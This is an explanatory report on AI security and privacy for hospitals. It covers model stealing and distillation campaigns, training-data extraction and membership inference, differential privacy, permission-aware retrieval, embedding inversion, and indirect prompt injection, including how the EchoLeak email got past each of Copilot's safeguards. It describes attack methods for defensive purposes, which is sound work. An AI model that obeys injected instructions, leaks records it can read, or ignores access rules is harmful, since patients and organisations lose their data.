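A competitor can copy much of what a model does without accessing its weight files, by asking it questions and keeping the answers. Most developers sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send prompts and receive answers. A limit on outgoing data that delays theft of the weights for months barely slows this method. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 150,000 answers would pass through a 1 Mb/s line in about 43 minutes.

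Someone copying a model through its interface can try to recover its weights or only imitate its behaviour. To recover the weights exactly, they must calculate them from the model's responses, which researchers have managed for only one layer of commercial language models. Distillation imitates the behaviour by training a second model on the first one's answers. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a very large scale.

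### Recovering one layer exactly

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, calculated the last layer of two OpenAI models from the outside. Before this layer, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

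scores = W × hidden state

A small version of Meta's Llama model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 4,096. It computes a score for every token from the same 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, each list of three scores is a point in space, and all the points lie on one plane. Anyone who collects enough points can detect the plane and infer that the hidden width is two. The tilt of the plane also contains information about the model's weights.

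Carlini and colleagues did the same in thousands of dimensions. They sent random prompts to an open model with a hidden width of 2,048 and counted how many independent directions the score lists covered. The count rose with each prompt and stopped at 2,048. They also recovered W from the same data, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. No number of queries can resolve that mixing, because different combinations of the last layer and the earlier layers produce identical answers.

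Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores. But OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. By pushing different tokens into the top five, the researchers could reconstruct the whole list. Extracting the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results.

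The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest Llama model the team tested, it has 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%, and a thief couldn't run anything with it. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that score lists can also reveal a bottleneck just below the last layer, but that is still very far from a working copy.

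OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Providers could remove logit bias altogether, but developers use it to keep answers in a fixed format. Forbidding customers only from combining it with probabilities would disrupt developers less, and makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible.

### Imitating the behaviour

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. Whoever is copying the model writes prompts that cover the skills they want, records the teacher's answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also train the student on the teacher's internal calculations, while an outsider normally gets only text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the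 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power they have for training.

The most valuable text to a copier is the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. The steps for a hard problem show a student model a method it can use on other problems, while the correct answer alone teaches it one fact. A copier can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts and explain the grades.

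The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects the copier never asked about. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Filters that run outside the model stay with the provider, and a training set of thousands of coding answers contains few examples of refusing a dangerous request. The Frontier Model Forum expects distilled models to learn "little, if any" of the safety training. This is plausible, but its brief includes no measurements, and a copier could add its own safety training.

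### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
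| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

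The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). WDEZ reports that by September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

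Some newer copying methods affect third parties. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes laboratories that silently passed their customers' requests on to Claude and bought transcripts of other users' conversations from resellers. If a clinic buys cheap access to a model through an unofficial reseller, its patients' details could end up in another AI lab's training data. Platforms that handle sensitive data should buy access only from the developer or an authorised cloud company.

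### The US government's accusations and China's denial

In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reports that the government planned to share intelligence with American developers, work out best practices for detection and look for ways to hold foreign groups accountable. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

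On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but don't accuse the government of directing it.

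The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six firms answered requests for comment. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had already responded to Anthropic's June accusation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, he says the whole industry uses distillation and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

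The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful. They object to the fake accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of the developers' terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media companies are suing American AI developers for training on their work without permission. That weakens the developers' moral position but doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

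The evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly good. Anthropic matched network addresses, payment methods and request data to the laboratories, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. However, both companies compete with the accused laboratories, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

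The evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. Counts of exchanges measure traffic, and nobody has published a comparison of the same student model trained with and without the copied answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

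The dispute also matters to buyers of these models. Hokkaido University Hospital runs Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. The Next Web sees the advisory as the kind that precedes talk of sanctions, so an institution that depends on a model from one of the six firms should know how it would replace that model.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

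Customer verification makes fake accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Honest students and small firms have to supply more proof of identity, and the provider has more personal data to protect. There is little sign yet that the checks work, since the largest campaign came after Anthropic announced them. Verification also can't stop someone using a customer's stolen key.

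Rate limits restrict how many requests each account can make. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent 3 million exchanges a day from 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. An honest programmer's coding agent can easily exceed that. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges a day, the same traffic would have needed 30,000 accounts, not many more than a single reseller network was already running. A limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would make the service useless for many paying customers.

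Detection across linked accounts looks more promising, because each of the copiers' prompts seems harmless on its own. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods, send requests at the same times and repeat similar prompts on one narrow skill. The agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. In the clearest success on record, Anthropic used this kind of detection to discover MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax had already obtained millions of answers, and resellers replace banned accounts with new ones.

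Honest customers can also look like copiers. A hospital that sends the same instructions with thousands of patient charts produces many similar requests on one narrow subject. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag about ten honest customers for each copier. A person therefore has to review the alarms before the provider blocks anyone. The analysis also requires prompt logs, which are sensitive.

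Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most useful training material from copiers. Claude normally shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, so a doctor or auditor can't follow every step that led to an answer. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that copiers have found ways to make the model reveal the full text anyway. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out plausible reasoning for answers it had already given, which can serve as training data even if it differs from the original steps.

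Reasoning can also leak through other functions of the service. In October 2026, security researchers at Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, which shortens long conversations so that the model can continue them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let them move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. A provider that hides reasoning on the screen has to protect it just as carefully wherever the service stores or transfers it.

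Restricting output scores is the defense with the best evidence, but that evidence covers only attacks that recover exact weights. Carlini and colleagues needed a quarter of a query per score when the interface returned the top five probabilities. When it returned none, their best method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many. Under this restriction, customers lose one way to see how confident the model is in each word. Restricting scores does not hinder distillation, which can work from plain text.

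The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers without telling them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives shallower reasoning and changes of style as examples. This makes the copied data less valuable, but the agencies report that copiers already test answers for such countermeasures. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it. That is unacceptable for a hospital, so its contract should require the provider to block a suspicious account openly instead of degrading its answers.

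Sharing indicators, such as the network addresses and payment details of known copiers, lets one company recognise an account that another has banned. Sharing has helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some campaigns, but no one has published figures on how many campaigns it stopped. SecureWorld notes that competing developers have no established system for sharing indicators, and that the advisory does not specify who would run one or what legal protection participants would have. If one company bans an honest customer by mistake, that customer could lose access to several models at once.

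None of these measures stops people from buying and selling conversations that others have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but copying through bought conversations much harder. The original user may be genuine, so the provider sees nothing unusual when the model answers.

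### Copying a model trained on private records

If a model has been fine-tuned on private data, its answers carry some of that data's value. NYU Langone's readmission model, for example, learned from hundreds of thousands of discharge notes. A company that could query such a model without limits might train its own model on the answers to make similar predictions, and profit from the notes without the hospital's or the patients' consent.

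The student may also learn personal details that the teacher has memorised and repeats in its answers. Whoever holds the copy can search it for these details without rate limits or logs. The hospital can correct its own model or delete a patient's record, but it can't change a copy on someone else's machines. Distillation should still expose less than theft of the weight files, because only details that affect the teacher's answers can reach the student.

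Exact recovery is a much greater danger when most of the model is public. Suppose a hospital takes a downloadable model, adds one small final layer that predicts readmissions, and trains only that layer on patient data. An outsider can run the public part, so the only unknown numbers are in the final layer. Each precise risk score gives the outsider one equation, and if the hidden width is 2,048, about 2,000 scores could be enough to solve for all the private weights. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2021 that extracted a private final layer from a model with a public base.

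The hospital can make copying harder by rounding the scores, with little inconvenience to its doctors, who seldom need to know that a risk is 14.2863% rather than 14%. Rounding doesn't prevent imitation, but it forces the copier to send many more requests. Restricting who can send requests helps more. Bonn's server accepts them only from the hospital's own network, so an outsider would first have to break in or recruit a member of staff. A hospital that offers its model to others gives up that protection, and should decide beforehand whether it may expose the patient data behind the model to the risk.

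## How does a model reveal the data it was trained on?

A language model can repeat passages from its training data, including names, phone numbers and whole pages of text. Storing such passages in the weights is called memorisation, and retrieving them, often through prompts alone, is called extraction. An attacker who already has someone's record can also try membership inference, which tests whether that record was in the training set. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes has to guard against both extraction and membership inference, because any user of the model, or anyone who steals it, could attempt them.

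### Why models memorise

In training, a model can learn to predict most text from patterns that many documents share, such as grammar or the usual dose of a drug. A patient's phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on made-up job applications. Each applicant had a portal number, computed by a hidden rule from details in the application. The models learned simple rules within a few passes through the data and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they memorised the numbers one applicant at a time.

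Models are much more likely to memorise data that is repeated in training. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to two billion weights on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number. Google's Gemma 2 produced 46.9% of the values that had appeared five times and 88.1% of those that had appeared ten times. The newer Gemma 3 produced almost none of the values that had appeared ten times but 61.7% of those that had appeared 50 times. Hospital charts such as Stanford's contain a great deal of this kind of repetition.

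Memorisation also grew when Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used fewer training examples, made larger adjustments to the weights at each step, or trained for longer. Developers usually stop training when the model's average error on held-out examples stops falling, and doing so avoided much of the memorisation. But the average depends mostly on common cases. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random number that the model could only memorise. It memorised those 20 almost perfectly while its average error looked good. A model may memorise the record of a patient with a rare disease in the same way.

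The effect of model size is less clear. Earlier studies summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that larger models consistently memorise more. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the same when training ran too long, but no consistent effect when it stopped on time.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its original training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models fine-tuned on novels reproduced from 2.5 to more than 15 times as much of the test books as the ordinary version of GPT-4o did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may therefore weaken a safeguard the developer built in.

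### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that contained contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT despite its safety training. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and the longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

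*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

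| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Did the team first have to get past a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, yielded nothing, which suggests that the models had memorised the other books rather than guessed them. Many copies of a famous novel circulate online, so these results can't show how easily someone could extract a record that appears only once. They do show that a model may still contain text its safeguards are meant to suppress.

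Short matches are weaker evidence, because some phrases are easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens correctly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good prediction. An auditor who tests a hospital's model should make the same comparison with records the hospital kept out of training.

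A model can also memorise text that nobody could extract by prompting it. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token book passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model had only a one in 10²⁷ chance of producing it, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. Someone who has stolen the weights can calculate these probabilities directly and could use them to test guesses, such as which of ten diagnoses the model most strongly associates with a named patient.

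### Was this patient in the training set?

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour has cancer.

Models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on. In the strongest attacks, the attacker tests for a record by training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Researchers usually report success as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

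For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion weights. When the target model had seen each example once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

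Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, which helps the attacker. Noor and colleagues measured AUCs above 0.96 for several models fine-tuned without protection. In another set of runs, which all used three passes, the AUCs were only 0.51 to 0.74, so the risk depends heavily on the training settings. The membership scores were almost useless for predicting which phone numbers and email addresses the models would reveal, so a hospital should test for extraction separately.

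An attack's average success can understate the risk to individual patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on each of several medical datasets and measured the attack's success for each patient. Across a whole dataset, the attack was often little better than guessing, but for some patients it was almost perfect. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients for whom the attack's AUC was at least 0.95 rose from zero with a small model to one in ten with a much larger one. In emergency-room data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset. These models classified images and records rather than generating text, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

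### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

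Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the training set included a certain record, which is odds of 1 to 1. If δ is negligible, nothing the observer learns from the model can multiply these odds by more than e^ε. With ε = 2, that factor is about 7.39, so the observer can reach at most 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 88%. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Largest factor for the odds | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
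|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It relies on gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example. The software repeats these steps:

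1. It picks a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C, so no record can pull the weights further than that.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, which masks the effect of any single record.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
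6. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total. Developers choose the noise and the number of steps so that the total stays within the chosen ε.

Clipping gradients alone isn't enough. When Noor and colleagues clipped them without adding noise, Llama 3.2 revealed almost none of the values repeated ten times but all of those repeated 50 times. With noise and ε = 5, none of the four models revealed anything in 9,600 attempts. Only 960 of those attempts involved values repeated 50 times, so the test could have missed a leak rate of a few in a thousand for such values.

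This result is better than the guarantee, which covers only one training example. For a value that appears in 50 examples, ε rises to 250, which is effectively no limit. The protection at 50 repetitions is therefore an experimental finding, and a better attack might defeat it.

Private training also made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma 2's from 86.5% to 73.8%.

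### VaultGemma and the limits of its guarantee

Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data from a model's original training. To protect that data too, Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers used very large batches of about 518,000 sequences because the noise is then smaller relative to the sum of the gradients. They prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. All the earlier Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

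VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in a trivia test, while an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size answered 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If someone's details appear in three sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 6, and an observer who was 50% sure that the details were in the training data could become 99.8% sure. An average Stanford chart would fill about 454 sequences, so the guarantee would not meaningfully protect the patient as a whole.

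Developers can better protect patients who contributed several records by treating all of a patient's records as one unit and limiting their combined effect on the model. Knolle and colleagues found that, with ε = 1 for each record, the attack on some of these patients succeeded more often than the guarantee for a single record would allow.

VaultGemma's guarantee also doesn't cover data added later. After Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it revealed 45.8% of the values repeated 50 times. In October 2026, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, still cited VaultGemma as the example of a privately trained language model. They thought mainstream developers were unlikely to adopt the method.

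### Cheaper measures

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, is a sensible first step. When Noor and colleagues varied how often the same 50 values appeared in Gemma 2's training data, the model revealed none of them after one appearance and 90% after ten. But near-copies also cause memorisation, and software that looks only for identical passages will miss them. It will also miss a phone number that appears in many notes that otherwise differ.

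Removing names and other identifiers from training data leaves the rest of each record, which a model can still reveal. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned two models on 5,000 artificial patient records, plus records for 100 extra patients, each with an invented drug name. Removing identifiers protected the drug names little better than doing nothing, because a drug name isn't an identifier. The test is a little unfair to a method designed to hide names, but a rare treatment can also identify a patient. Attackers can also reconstruct many removed names from context, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026).

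Zhao and colleagues had more success when another model rewrote each record and replaced rare details with plausible fictional ones. This protected the drug names even when a record appeared 64 times, and reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the rewriting model has to read the original records. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most protection, but a hospital would have to trust it with patient charts. A small downloadable model gave less protection. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI. Rewriting may also remove the unusual details that a model needs to recognise a rare disease.

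TRAP, the method Ustaomeroglu and colleagues named their paper after, leaves the records unchanged. It trains a reference model on half of them and the main model on the other half, and penalises the main model when it predicts a token much better than the reference model does. The penalty doesn't apply to patterns that appear in both halves. On student essays and clinical cases, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. The researchers haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it, and it gives no mathematical guarantee.

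Output filters block answers that contain known private or copyrighted text. They can stop accidental leaks, but Ahmed and colleagues got past several filters by changing their request settings. Filters also offer no protection once someone has stolen the model's weights.

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a trained model, usually through further training. A hospital might use it when a patient withdraws consent, because retraining from scratch is expensive. But Ha and colleagues cite many studies in which the information came back after someone rephrased the question, trained the model a little more or compressed its weights. Their alternative, Whiteout, overwrites a person's birthday or address with a false one, using about ten training examples. It withstood their attacks on seven models. Overwriting may suit a public figure's home address, but a false fact about a patient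 could mislead a doctor.

The safest option is to keep the records out of the model's weights and have the system retrieve them when a query requires them. The hospital can then correct or delete a record without changing the model, though it still has to control who can retrieve the records.

### When is a model anonymous?

If a model counts as anonymous, the GDPR's rules on personal data don't apply to its weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024. Two things must both be insignificant:

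- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment has to cover all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, authorities should judge models case by case under the opinion, which dates from 17 December 2024. Developers should document their risk assessment. The law firm CMS writes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

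A hospital therefore can't make its model anonymous just by filtering the answers, because the weights might leak without the filter. A good average result in a membership test isn't enough either, since a few patients may still be easy to identify. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Even a small ε for each record may not protect a patient with hundreds of notes. Unless the hospital has strong evidence that a model fine-tuned on patient notes is anonymous, it should protect the model as carefully as the notes themselves.

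## How do AI assistants leak the documents they are allowed to read?

If a hospital doesn't train a model on patient records, the model can't memorise them, but the hospital's assistant still has to read the records to answer questions about them. The assistant can show a record to a user who has no right to see it. An outsider can also plant text that makes the assistant send records outside the hospital.

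### Assistants with wider access than their users

In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model computes a list of numbers for each passage, and the software adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's to the prompt. Neither step checks who is asking. The software needs an account that can read everything to build the index, so the assistant has wider access than most of its users. If a nurse asks about pay, the best match may be the director's contract. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested a system whose customers shared one document store. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the test questions retrieved another customer's data. Adding a check eliminated the leaks and hardly slowed the system. Both researchers work at Red Hat, and they ran the tests in open-source software that implements their own design.

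### Where to check permissions

The safest place to check permissions is inside the database. Each passage carries a label that lists who may read it, and the search considers only passages the user may see, so forbidden text never leaves the database. But the labels are copies of permissions from another system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that every change to a document's permissions has to reach every one of its passages.

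Checking permissions after the search is easier to build. The database returns its best matches from the whole collection, and a second program removes the forbidden ones before the model sees them. If that program fails, nothing else keeps the forbidden text from the model. Removing matches can also make the answers worse. If a user is allowed to read one passage in ten, on average only one of the ten best matches remains, and the system has to examine about ten times as many candidates to find ten the user can read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, warn that missing a permitted record in a clinical search can change a treatment decision.

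Keeping a separate index for each role avoids both problems but requires a copy of each passage for every role that may read it. In a three-role example, Han and colleagues calculate that this takes 1.5 times the storage. Hospitals have far more roles, and many employees hold several. For users who may read most of the collection, a single index with a filter is more efficient.

An index's copy of document permissions can also be out of date. Suppose an index holds a patient's discharge letter as 12 passages, each labelled as readable by the oncology ward. The patient works on that ward and asks the hospital to hide the letter from colleagues. Staff change its permissions in the record system at 9 a.m., but if the index copies permissions only at 2 a.m., the assistant can quote the letter to the whole ward for another 17 hours. Separate indexes have the same delay because the letter stays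 searchable until software removes its 12 passages from the ward's index. A check after the search can exclude the letter immediately if it reads the current permissions from the record system.

It therefore makes sense to combine the methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an insurance company that filters by label during the search, checks again afterwards and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) adds that the assistant should retrieve only public material if the information about a user's permissions is missing or out of date.

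Two other leaks can occur even with a good search filter. An assistant may call other software with its own credentials instead of the user's, which is one reason agents need identities tied to the person they act for. A long conversation may still contain a document that the user is no longer allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing recommend passing the user's permissions to every tool and rechecking them at each turn, on a server that the user can't modify.

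*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI agents respect access rules without outside enforcement. On 12 tasks in which the agent first had to establish its right to read something, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 86.1% of runs, and in every run when given a checklist. Twelve tasks are too few to trust the perfect score, and without the checklist the agent failed about one run in seven, which is far too often if nothing else protects patient records. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes leaving access control to ordinary software that applies fixed rules and never reads the user's request, so the wording of the request cannot influence its decisions.

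### Recovering text from embeddings

Researchers have shown that a thief can often recover text from its embedding, the list of numbers that a model produces to represent it. Some organisations keep embeddings in the belief that they are no longer storing the text. The thief needs access to the same embedding model, which anyone can buy if the model is commercial, and trains two further models. The first guesses the text from its embedding. The second embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess, repeating this several times if necessary.

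*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced this method and recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as 89% of the full names in embedded clinical notes. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. With at most five rounds of correction, the method recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. For an embedding model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

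The health prompts were single sentences of 60 to 80 characters, and many may have been easy to guess because they began with the same few words. Passages in a hospital's index are usually longer and less uniform, so the 47.4% doesn't apply to them. The result for names is more worrying, because it comes from real clinical notes and a name is enough to identify a patient. A hospital should therefore encrypt its embeddings, restrict access to them and delete them along with the record, as it would the notes.

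### Instructions hidden in documents

Indirect prompt injection can work even when permissions are perfect. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in text that the assistant reads while working for a legitimate user. The attacker doesn't have to get past the access check, because the assistant has already passed it (*AGENTCAP*, 2026). The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are information. Programmers can protect a database from a similar attack by accepting only input in a fixed format, but ordinary language has none.

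Such an attack can steal data only if three conditions hold together:

- the assistant can read private data;
- it also reads content that an outsider can influence;
- there is some way for information to get out.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, the files that Hokkaido's assistant searches contain no patient records, so if the assistant followed an instruction hidden in one file, it would find no records in the others.

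### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, met all three conditions in early 2025. It could read an employee's emails and files, anyone could send that employee an email, and the program that displayed its answers loaded images from the internet. The security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the program tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

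Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how each safeguard failed:

| Safeguard | Why it failed | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to a colleague | Keep outsiders' emails out of prompts that contain internal files |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed another standard one | Remove every outside address, however the model writes it |
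| A browser rule that loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any outside address on request | Approve only sites that can't forward requests |

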